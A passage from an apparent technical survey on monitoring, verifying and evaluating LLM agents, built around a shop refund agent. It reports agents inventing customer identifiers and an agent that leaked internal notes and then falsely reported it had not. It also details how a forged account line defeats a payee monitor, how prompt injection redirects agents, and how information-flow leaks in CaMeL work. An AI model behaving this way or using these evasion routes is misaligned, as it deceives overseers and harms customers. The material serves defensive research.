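where h is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe ending. Suppose that after looking up an order, the shop's agent checks the return next in 90% of past runs. In the other 10%, it first writes to the customer that a refund is coming. After such a promise it pays without checking 40% of the time, and otherwise it does the check. After a check it pays wrongly 0.5% of the time. The risks are then:

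- After a check: 0.5%
- After a promise: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.005 ≈ 40%
- After the lookup: 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.403 ≈ 4.5%

With a 20% threshold, the monitor does nothing after the lookup but steps in after the promise, although no rule forbids promising a refund. With a 4% threshold, it would interrupt every run at the lookup. The shop therefore has to choose a threshold by weighing missed warnings against needless interruptions.

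These estimates depend on how many past runs there are and which states they reached. If 100 past runs contained a promise and 40 of them went wrong, the true share is probably between 31% and 50%. If only five contained one and two went wrong, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 77%. If a new kind of attack puts the agent in a state that no past run reached, there is no data to estimate from.

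Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard cut unsafe actions by 65.37% in a study of household agents, leaving about a third of them. A fixed rule is better wherever the shop can write one, because it blocks every refund without a return, not just the ones that look likely. Probabilities are more useful for harms that nobody can trace to a single forbidden call.

### Replaying recorded attacks

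Live tests of agents are slow and expensive, and the models give different answers each time, so Kekatos and colleagues instead ran monitors over existing records of agents under attack. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. They used the attacks in AgentDojo and STAC, along with R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

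| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs by GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | It has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

For AgentDojo, the harmful runs are the attacks that succeeded. On STAC, four monitors flagged the same number of runs: the team's own program, the established tool MonPoly, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, and DejaVu, which uses a different method. This agreement makes a bug in the checking unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

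These rules are crude as general rules. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so a list of keywords would have worked as well there. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents are meant to move money. In the travel tasks, they caught 16.5% of successful attacks and flagged 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that such rules can pick out runs for people to review but shouldn't block anything by themselves.

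The timing of the alarms was more encouraging. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which is soon enough to block it. On STAC, where the harm is in the last step by design, the first alarm came before that step in 11.8% of the 483 runs and at that step in 61.5%. The rest raised no alarm.

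Mistakes in sorting tool calls into types also caused missed detections. The software looked for words in the tools' names and treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because "slack" contains "ack", the software counted 595 calls that added people to or removed them from Slack, a workplace chat service, as approvals, which silenced every later alarm in those runs. The logic was correct, but its input included approvals that nobody had given. Fixing the matching raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

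Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low score on R-Judge, 23.6%, to a limit of this type of monitor, because most of the harm there lies in the meaning of a text. But on the same 571 records, Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe ones, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Its rules came from R-Judge's own list of risks, and they can search message text for patterns as well as check tool calls. The low score therefore seems to reflect the five general rules Kekatos and colleagues used, not a limit of monitoring. However, rules written from a benchmark's list of risks may not work as well on risks from elsewhere.

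The same caution applies to the two teams' results on AgentDojo. In a replay of runs by 22 models, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked only 0.8% of the useful work. It blocks a call that changes something if the target came from a tool's output and isn't on the task's list of legitimate targets. That list comes partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a shop wouldn't have for new emails, so the shop should expect more false alarms or more missed attacks. In a second version, Xiao and colleagues learned rules from the attacks themselves and cut successful attacks to 1.7%, but they tested the rules on those same attacks and rightly treat the result as a diagnostic.

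A replay can't show what an agent does after a block, because the recorded run continues as if nothing had been blocked. A live agent might ask a person, give up or find another way to do the same harm, so replays don't measure whether blocking leads to tasks being done safely. A flagged harmless run isn't necessarily a lost task either, since the agent might have asked for approval and continued. The false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is based on only 123 harmless runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The runs come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may fall for different attacks.

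### When the attacker writes the history

A rule that checks where a payee came from raises fewer false alarms than one that flags every payment. But it relies on the record of the run, which includes text that strangers wrote. Kekatos and colleagues tested this weakness by adding one line to what the agent reads. The line named the attacker's account and was formatted as an account entry.

The line stopped the payee rule from flagging 94.0% of the 403 attacked banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 runs. The monitor accepted anything in the right format as a genuine entry, so the line didn't need to deceive a model. Putting the same account number in an ordinary sentence had no effect.

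They then changed the rule so that a payee counts as known only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made. Because the planted line doesn't answer any lookup, the failures fell to 0%. The new rule caught the same number of attacks as the old one and did not raise more false alarms. The two rules give identical results on runs without a planted line, so a developer who tests only on normal traffic can't discover that the old rule is broken.

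The repair doesn't help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. The rule also counts past senders as known payees, so an attacker who first sends the victim a penny would probably pass as one. Kekatos and colleagues also suggest asking for explicit confirmation of new payees and tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, but they couldn't test either idea on these records.

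### What a check before the action guarantees

If every refund has to pass through the monitor, the monitor can enforce the shop's ordering rule, so the framework will never send a refund request unless the record shows a confirmed return. This guarantee, which no prompt can provide, holds however badly the model errs and whatever a customer has written to it.

The guarantee covers only the record, and the world can change between the check and the payment. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else alters the tools' data while Agent-C works. In a shop, two agents may each read "not refunded" for the same kettle, pass their checks and pay, so the customer is refunded twice even though each trace obeys the rules. To prevent this, the payment system itself has to check the refund status in the same operation that moves the money.

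A monitor also checks each call without knowing which calls will follow. Suppose a customer wants her money back instead of a replacement kettle. The agent cancels the replacement, which is allowed, and then requests the refund, which the monitor blocks because the old kettle hasn't come back yet. She has neither a kettle nor her money, although the agent never broke a rule. Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. To rule out this kind of outcome, someone has to examine the possible paths through the workflow before the agent runs.

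Some harm involves no tool call that the monitor could block. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and in others the agent's reply gave the attacker what he wanted. The shop could also treat replies as actions and check them before the agent sends them, but it would then rely on fallible judgements about what a text reveals.

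## Does blocking unsafe actions lead to tasks done safely?

A monitor that blocks a £60 refund protects the shop's money, but it may leave a customer with a valid claim unpaid. Evaluators therefore have to record both whether the agent finished each task correctly and whether it broke a rule along the way to learn whether tasks get done safely.

### Three rates

Suppose the shop tests its agent without a monitor on 100 refund requests. A task counts as finished if the shop's records end up correct, so rightly refusing a refund also counts.

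| | No rule broken | A rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 45 | 15 |
| Not finished | 30 | 10 |

The *success rate* (SR) is the share of tasks finished, here 60%. The *safe success rate* (SSR) is the share finished without breaking any rule, 45%. The *unsafe success rate* (USR) is the difference, 15%. Let R_i be 1 if the agent finished task i and 0 if not, and let V_i be 1 if it broke a rule during that task and 0 if not. For n tasks,

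SR = (1/n) Σ R_i

SSR = (1/n) Σ R_i (1 − V_i)

USR = SR − SSR

In ten tasks, the agent broke a rule and also failed the task. These failures may do the most damage, but they don't lower any of the rates more than harmless failures would.

Suppose the shop adds a monitor that blocks every violation and nothing else. It blocks actions on 25 tasks, and the agent finds a permitted way to finish five of them and gives up on the other 20. SR falls to 50%, SSR rises to 50% and USR drops to zero. A manager who looked only at SR would think the monitor had made the agent worse. Without those five recoveries, SSR would have stayed at 45%, because blocking alone doesn't turn unsafe successes into safe ones. A monitor that also blocks permitted actions can push SSR below where it started.

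### The Verifier Tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured all three rates on τ-bench. They ran each of 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times with every combination of two open models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs. Another small model played the customer.

In the plain design, the model calls tools directly. In Triad, the same model plans each step, proposes an action, and then acts as a verifier that approves or rejects it. Triad-Safety adds the company's policy rules to the verifier's instructions. A rejected action goes back to the model with the reason. After three rejections in one turn, the framework carries out the last proposal anyway, which happened in only 28 runs. Each cell below gives SR, then SSR.

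| Model and tasks | Plain | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier caught as many as 94% of the rule-breaking actions the model proposed, but SSR stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. The extra planning and checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

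The table doesn't support the claim that blocking makes safe completion rarer, though people often cite it as evidence for this. SSR was already between 0.0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or raised it slightly.

The main cause of the low SSR was that the models invented customer identifiers. In one retail run of the plain design, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345 instead. According to Sah and colleagues, the lookup worked, and the benchmark gave the run full marks. GPT-OSS-20B did something of this kind in 93.7% of its retail runs. (Its airline violations were more mixed, and many involved acting without the customer's explicit consent.)

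The verifier catches 94% of violations but missed many invented names because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. It was given this instruction because an agent has to search before it can confirm anyone's identity, but the model invented names at that same step. The 94% presumably covers other violations. Sah and colleagues propose, but didn't test, plain code that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the run. This seems the right remedy, and it resembles the repaired payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested.

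Dantas and colleagues explain the result differently in their survey, writing that agents fabricate identifiers when a block closes the legitimate route, and then keep looking for other unsafe routes. But the John Doe run had no verifier, so no block could have provoked the lookup.

### What happened after a block

Sah and colleagues describe recovery after a block as low, ranging from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero in retail. They define recovery rate as the share of runs with at least one block that ended in success, whether safe or unsafe. In the shop example, 5 of the 25 runs with a block would count as recoveries, a rate of 20%, and the monitor raised SSR by five points.

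Across both verifier designs, runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejection or other error, which are the fair baseline. These agents failed about four tasks in five whether or not the verifier rejected an action. The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on three rejections for breaking safety rules, none of which led to success.

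Agents recovered well from some blocked actions. In one run, GPT-OSS-20B under Triad-Safety dealt with an airline customer who demanded a full refund, insisting that he had booked ten hours ago, though the booking record was older than the 24-hour limit. The agent planned to pay, but the verifier rejected the plan, and the agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to a person. Sah and colleagues present this run as a safe success, yet they report a 0.0% safe success rate for that model and design on airline tasks. Unless the run came from a separate batch, their audit must have counted a violation in it. The audit, a script that they cross-checked with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, may have been too strict.

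### How far the result carries

The verifier in this study was a small language model checking its own work, not a formal monitor that can guarantee the shop's ordering rule, so the 94% is weak evidence about how such monitors perform.

The benchmark itself has faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, drops 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors in their grading or description. Some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so no agent can complete those tasks safely. On the 26 remaining tasks, 13 other agents had success rates from 32% to 83% and compliance scores from 0.67 to 0.99. The most successful agent scored 0.98 for compliance. If that score is the share of runs without a violation, the agent's SSR was at least 81%.

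Weaker models do break rules often. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs on a newer version of the benchmark and found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. So the high violation rates that Sah and colleagues report are believable for weaker models, even if their audit overcounted.

Dantas and colleagues searched for a replication in May 2026 and found none. The closest later test may be *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), which compared a plain agent with one that had a planner and a model-based verifier, on 80 τ-bench tasks. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent with the verifier did 3.75 percentage points better on the half of the tasks used to choose between the two designs, but the same as the plain agent on the other half. This matches Sah and colleagues'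 finding that such a verifier hardly changes overall success, though it again concerns a small model.

### When blocking helps the agent finish

Checks written as code look better in tests. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined the combinations of task and model in which a monitor had blocked at least one action, 33 in airline service and 72 in retail. With the monitor, compliance improved and the agents finished about as many tasks as without it.

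Blocking can even raise the success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short Python checks on a call's arguments and the state of the database. The checks block forbidden changes that would otherwise go through silently and could leave the records in a state the agent can't repair, making the task fail. Because the records stay intact, the agent can try again. For instance, if the shop's agent is about to cancel the wrong order, a check blocks the call, and the agent can still cancel the right one.

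A refusal is more useful if the agent learns what to do instead. Agent-C, which makes the model rewrite a forbidden call, more than doubled the share of retail tasks that one model finished within policy. *LeanGuard* (2026) goes further by returning the rule that the call broke, searching for an edit that keeps the customer's purpose, and proving that the edited call is permitted. If the agent asked for a £600 refund on a £60 kettle, an edit could change the amount to £60. The proof doesn't show that the customer is owed £60, which remains a judgement because she may have bought two kettles.

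Crude blocking can make an agent complete fewer tasks without preventing any attacks. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small model screened tool calls and blocked those it classified as risky. On banking tasks, it intervened on 91% of calls and cut the attack success rate from 8.3% to zero, with almost no change in the task success rate. On general office tasks, the same model cut the task success rate from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack had succeeded without it.

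Whether blocking unsafe actions leads to tasks done safely depends on both the monitor and the agent. If the agent can find a permitted way to do a task, a precise check usually reduces task completion only slightly and sometimes improves it. For an agent that fails most tasks anyway, the same check mainly prevents harm, which may still be reason enough to install it.

### Credit only for rule-abiding success

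Most benchmarks for agents that use websites score only whether the agent finished. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, give credit only if the agent also kept every rule, a measure they call Completion under Policy:

CuP_t = C_t · 1[Σ_d V_t^d = 0]

C_t is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, and V_t^d counts the agent's violations in category d, such as acting without consent or making up data. The bracket equals 1 if there were no violations in any of the six categories and 0 otherwise. Averaged over tasks, this is the same measure as SSR.

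The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business applications and 3,057 rules, about eight per task. Three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% within the rules, so roughly 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. For these figures, each agent had three attempts at a task and needed only one to succeed. Each agent completed 2% to 5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none had a monitor.

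CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues infer that agents lack robust ways of handling several constraints at once. But CuP could fall this much simply because there are more rules to break, even if agents follow each rule as reliably as before. If agents complete 24.3% of tasks, and 18.2% without breaking the one active rule, they follow that rule in about 75% of completed tasks. With five independent rules of the same difficulty, CuP would be 0.243 × 0.75⁵, or about 6%.

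Newer models do better on a comparable standard. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts a case as passed only when every required condition holds, including that the agent established each necessary fact before acting on it. GPT-5.6 passed 65.4% of cases in one agent framework and 61.0% in another. Both rates are far above 15%, though the tasks differ. A shop would still be unlikely to accept an agent that fails more than a third of cases.

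### A joint test by two governments

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The 12 tasks included welcoming new employees, booking flights and handling refunds. Each institute built its own test software and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs across both institutes. A fourth model played the user and judged each run against a list of yes-or-no questions.

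The agents met 74% to 94% of the individual correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the individual safety criteria. But only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs met all the criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute.

In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the models met every correctness criterion in every run, but none of those runs was fully safe. The third model was always safe but slightly less correct, and 80% of its runs met both standards.

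In the refund task, the customer's file carries an internal risk warning, so the agent should pass the case to a supervisor without mentioning the warning. In one run, the agent reminded itself of this rule, asked the customer for the supervisor's email address, and then sent the customer a message listing the warning and the internal notes. In its closing report, it said it had not revealed them. Anyone who judged the run by that report would have marked it safe, and a monitor that checks only refunds would also have missed the leak.

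Agents also invented identifiers here. In a few runs of the onboarding task, they guessed a colleague's email address instead of looking it up, and sent messages to a domain the company didn't use.

On the same six tasks, one model met every criterion in 58.3% of the Singapore institute's runs and 35.0% of the Korean institute's. Baek and colleagues intended some differences between the test environments, but a 23-point gap is a reason to distrust any single percentage for an agent's safety, including those from τ-bench.

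An agent can also appear safe because it fails at its task. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked such criteria "not applicable" and reported how often this happened (up to 19.1% of safety criteria). *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) encountered the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the tasks in which it reached the risky step, but it failed before that step in about 40% of tasks, so the unsafe share of all tasks was about 30%. A more capable version that behaved the same way at the risky step would reach it more often and so have a higher unsafe share.

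### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues rated the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine for judging how far to trust a body of evidence. Ratings run from "High" to "Very Low". Each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four faults: weak study methods, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data.

| Claim | Evidence | Rating |
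|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | One benchmark, 16 agents | Moderate |
| Over 90% of models' temporal-logic formulas are well formed | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Models translate 24.8% to 34.2% of planning problems correctly | One benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement gives 100% compliance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
| Checks of a workflow find structural defects in under a second | One study, 18 workflows | Very Low |
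| Probabilistic monitors warn up to 15.84 seconds ahead | One study, two domains | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success | One study | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | One study | Very Low |
| Models using Dafny complete 86% of proofs | One study | Very Low |

Of the two "Moderate" claims, one describes how unsafe agents from 2024 were and the other concerns grammar, so neither is about whether a formal method makes an agent safer.

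Dantas and colleagues lowered their rating of the claim about safe success by three levels because of methods, narrow test conditions and reliance on one study. The claim's wording is a bigger problem than its rating, since safe success didn't fall in that study. They also started from a higher rating than GRADE's guidelines, which place observational studies at "Low". When three of them repeated the search in September, they found 11 relevant papers missing from the survey. The ratings are best read as a warning against relying on exact figures.

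A convincing study would run the same capable agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor, and report safe and unsafe successes as well as safe and unsafe failures. It would include tasks where the agent should act and tasks where it should refuse, as the newer τ²-bench does, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). Otherwise, an agent that always refuses could score well. Dantas and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish their code, fix model versions, report uncertainty over repeated runs, and have several laboratories use the same tasks.

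The researchers would also have to agree on what a violation is. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators gave the same verdict on policy compliance in only 65% to 74% of cases, and no automatic evaluator did better than a rule that marks every run compliant. The paper proposes setting aside the policy clauses that need interpretation and turning each of the others into a check on specific events. A shop that has already written its rules for a monitor has done much of this work.

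Such a study would need about 1,500 independent tasks with the monitor and another 1,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in SSR from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks with and without the monitor reduces the number needed, but the 26 clean airline tasks are still far too few. Even repeating them a hundred times would mostly measure how the agent handles those 26 tasks.

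## What can be proved before an agent runs?

A proof can cover every possible run of an agent, including runs under attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas even a test with 3,000 tasks can't show what the agent will do on the next one. But it is hard to find something about an agent that one can prove.

### Why nobody proves the model safe

A proof that a language model never requests a wrongful refund would have to cover every text the model might read. The model computes its output from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a method for following those calculations over all possible texts. It is also unclear what the proof should show, since the same refund request is right or wrong depending on whether the customer returned the kettle.

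Some researchers calculate how often a model breaks a rule when prompts come from a stated distribution. That rate may not hold under attack, because attackers choose their own prompts. Moon and Varshney argue that every safety method applied to the model itself depends on some property of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify.

The alternative is to treat the model's output as arbitrary and prove something about the software around it. Verification tools usually do this with *havoc*, which lets a value be anything its type allows. If the shop's payment code blocks every wrongful refund, whatever request arrives, this rule holds even if the model is broken or under an attacker's control. But such a proof must hold for the worst possible model, so it can't show that the agent will help the customer.

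### Checking every path through a workflow

Many companies fix the order of an agent's steps in a graph. Suppose the shop requires staff to approve every refund, and its graph looks like this:

| Step | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| Look up order | Check return |
| Check return | Staff approval, Wait and retry, Explain refusal |
| Wait and retry | Refund |
| Staff approval | Refund, Explain refusal |
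| Refund | Send email |
| Explain refusal | Send email |
| Send email | End |

A developer added "Wait and retry" for days when the courier's website is down. It should lead back to "Check return", but the developer connected it to "Refund". The path Look up order → Check return → Wait and retry → Refund therefore skips approval. Tests would miss this unless the courier's website was down during one of them.

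*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds such paths. The program reads the graph from code written for any of four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). To check approval, it deletes every human step from the graph and finds the steps the agent can still reach from the start. If "Refund" is among them, some path avoids approval, and the program prints that path. Otherwise, every path to "Refund" must go through a person.

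*Model checking* extends this search to rules about order. The checker turns the rule into a small state machine, here with the states "not approved", "approved" and "violated". It then explores every combination of a step and a state that a run could reach. The shop's graph has eight steps, counting "End", so there are at most 8 × 3 = 24 combinations, however often a workflow loops. The search finds "Refund" combined with "not approved", which violates the rule. The same kind of search could find a path on which the agent cancels a replacement kettle before checking the return.

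Xavier and colleagues tried their program on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, deliberately including some faults. Five had structural defects, such as a step from which the run could never continue. Ten had no human step at all. The reported precision for this last check, 0.75 with one false alarm, implies that only three of the ten were clear faults and that the other six were debatable. The test shows that the program finds the faults it looks for, but not how common those faults are in real companies. More usefully, the program's search found a missing review of a drafted email that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. The structural checks are also fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 steps, while the 18 workflows had between 5 and 12.

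The proof is reliable only if the graph is accurate, though. In LangGraph code, the program treats any step with "human" in its name as a human step, so a step called "human_readable_summary" would presumably count as approval. Even with the right labels, the approval check shows only that the path includes a human step. If the developer had connected a staff refusal to "Refund", the graph would still pass.

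The program's rule language also has no operators for past events, so "an approval came earlier" is hard to write in it. One of the 15 example policies is supposed to require approval for deploying new software, but its formula requires an approval after one deployment and before the next. The formula can be violated only at a second deployment, so a team that deployed once and never got approval would pass.

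The search also ignores the conditions at each branch, so it may report a path that no real run could take. This causes false alarms but no missed violations. If the framework adds steps while the agent runs, someone has to check the new graph.

AgentVerify similarly treats the model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite-state machine. It supplies temporal-logic templates for rules about memory, tool calls and human approval. A light monitor checks some rules during the run, and a more thorough analysis examines recorded runs afterwards. This analysis can find violations in those runs but can't rule them out in others. Dantas and colleagues rate the study behind AgentVerify at high risk of bias.

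### Proving that a filter follows its contract

An agent that chooses its own steps has no fixed graph to search. The shop can still prove something about the code that filters the agent's actions. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write this filter from a request in English. The model produces a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with a contract that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the likeliest reading if no user is available, and then runs automatic tests. Finally Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove

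{C_pre} p {C_post}

This is called a Hoare triple. It means that if C_pre is true before the program p runs, C_post is true afterwards. For the shop, C_pre could require the amount and the order total to be whole numbers of pence. C_post could require that the function returns "allow" only if the item has come back and the amount is above zero but no more than the order total.

If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the function or the contract. Letting the model revise the contract is risky, since a weaker contract is easier to satisfy. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user must check by hand that the contract expresses what the user meant.

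A larger gap appears at run time. The filter needs inputs such as the amount and whether the item has come back, and in VeriGuard another language model extracts them from the agent's data. If a customer writes "your warehouse already has my kettle", that model might record the kettle as returned. The proven function would then allow a wrongful refund even though it applied its rules correctly. The shop could avoid this by having ordinary code read the return status from its database, though the system would be less flexible.

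In tests on the Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 50–64%, depending on the model, to zero. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action without any code or proof, also cut the rate to zero. But agents finished more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guard (63.3% against 40.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 85.1% against 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4). When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. So these experiments give no evidence that the proof stopped any attacks, though it might still matter for inputs that the tests didn't cover.

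### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

Prompt injection works because the model reads instructions and untrusted text together, and neither a graph check nor a filter changes this. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which separates instructions from untrusted text. As *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains, a privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables that the privileged model can refer to but not read, and ordinary code fills in the values when a tool runs.

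Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's agent to handle a return request that came by email. The privileged model might write this plan:

1. Have the quarantined model find the order number in the email, and call it x.
2. Check whether the item in order x has come back.
3. If it has, refund order x to the original payment method.

If the email also contains "send your customer list to this address", the quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it cannot send anything, and the plan has no such step. The attacker can still influence the values taken from the email. If the plan also took the payee from the email, the attacker could substitute their own account. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system, FIDES, in which hostile text can likewise make the isolated model give incorrect answers.

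CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, therefore also tracks the data. Its privileged model writes the plan as code. An interpreter then runs the code, labels each value by its source, and checks the labels before sensitive tool calls. The shop could use these labels to refuse any payment whose payee came from an email.

Tracking labels correctly is difficult. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a leak in CaMeL that resembles a problem known since the early days of the field. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false only if the customer's balance is low, and then emails an outsider if "rich" is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret and lets the email through. The outsider learns from the email that the balance is high.

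CaMeL also leaks through the loop that retries a failed plan, because this loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can trigger enough attempts could recover the whole secret. CaMeL has no theorem that would have ruled out these leaks.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of probabilistic noninterference for it, which means that secrets can't change the probability of a public result. The theorem covers agents that write and run new code, but not what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The theorems apply directly to the interpreter that calls the language model, so users don't have to run a separate, unproven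 version.

Randori is an agent built in this language. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of tasks with its policy checks on. CaMeL completed 37.5% with its checks on and 66.7% without them. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. The test also had only 16 different tasks, so each percentage is uncertain by about 20 points or more in either direction.

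Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. About two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy to resist, because the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never involve. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's plan had marked the file as trusted before the agent read it. Without that marking, the attack would fail, but the agent also couldn't complete the task when the file was genuine.

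A plan fixed in advance can also let an attacker choose the agent's actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's model wrote a plan containing a loop that carried out whatever instruction it found in the file.

### Which leaks did the attack add?

Strict noninterference would forbid many useful agents. A calendar assistant that tells anyone who asks when its user is free reveals private data by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has also exists in the reference agent. By this definition, an injected order to send a password reset code adds a leak, but an injected order to send the calendar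 does not, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information.

Dongol proves that a simple "fence" achieves this for every fixed plan. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call and never restores it. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It also assumes that the attacker can't see refused calls or any effect of displaying a reply, such as an image loading from the attacker's server. The proofs, which also cover 25 small example agents, take up about 31,600 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

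The fence is too restrictive for the shop's support agent, which would lose its refund and email tools as soon as it read a customer's message. The shop could require staff approval instead. In one of Dongol's examples, however, a user approves the next message without fixing its contents, and an injected call uses that approval to send private data. The shop's staff should therefore approve a specific refund, such as "£60 on order 4821 to the original card", rather than just "one refund".

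Relative security can also permit an injection that makes an agent reveal much more than it normally would. Suppose the shop's agent will tell a caller whether a guessed postcode is correct. An injection that makes it reveal the whole postcode then counts as relatively secure, because the right guess could already tell any two postcodes apart. Dongol offers a stricter definition that excludes this case.

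These guarantees depend on having a plan before the agent reads anything. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, and *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan made in advance can't use facts that appear only during the run. *Trident* (2026) loosens this restriction. Its planner can query a separate model about the untrusted data, but receives an answer only if it is on a short list fixed beforehand. For the shop, the list might be "refund", "replacement" and "complaint". A hostile email could still make the model choose the wrong answer from the list, but it couldn't get its own text to the planner.

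### A theorem about the framework

Moon and Varshney prove a property of the agent framework without restricting how the model plans. Their theorem starts with a fixed type of action. In the shop, this type could consist of Lookup(order), Refund(order, amount) and Email(order, text). The model may choose any value of this type, including Refund(4821, £600), but nothing outside it.

A *boundary event* is what the framework then lets out into the world, such as "£60 paid". If the framework rejects the action, the event is "nothing happened". Write

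s –(a, e)→ s′

when action a in state s can produce event e and the next state s′. There must be at least one such step for every state and action, so the framework always has a defined response. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true or false of each step. For the shop, it could be false when e is a payment for an item that hasn't come back, or one that takes the order's refunds above what the customer paid, and true otherwise.

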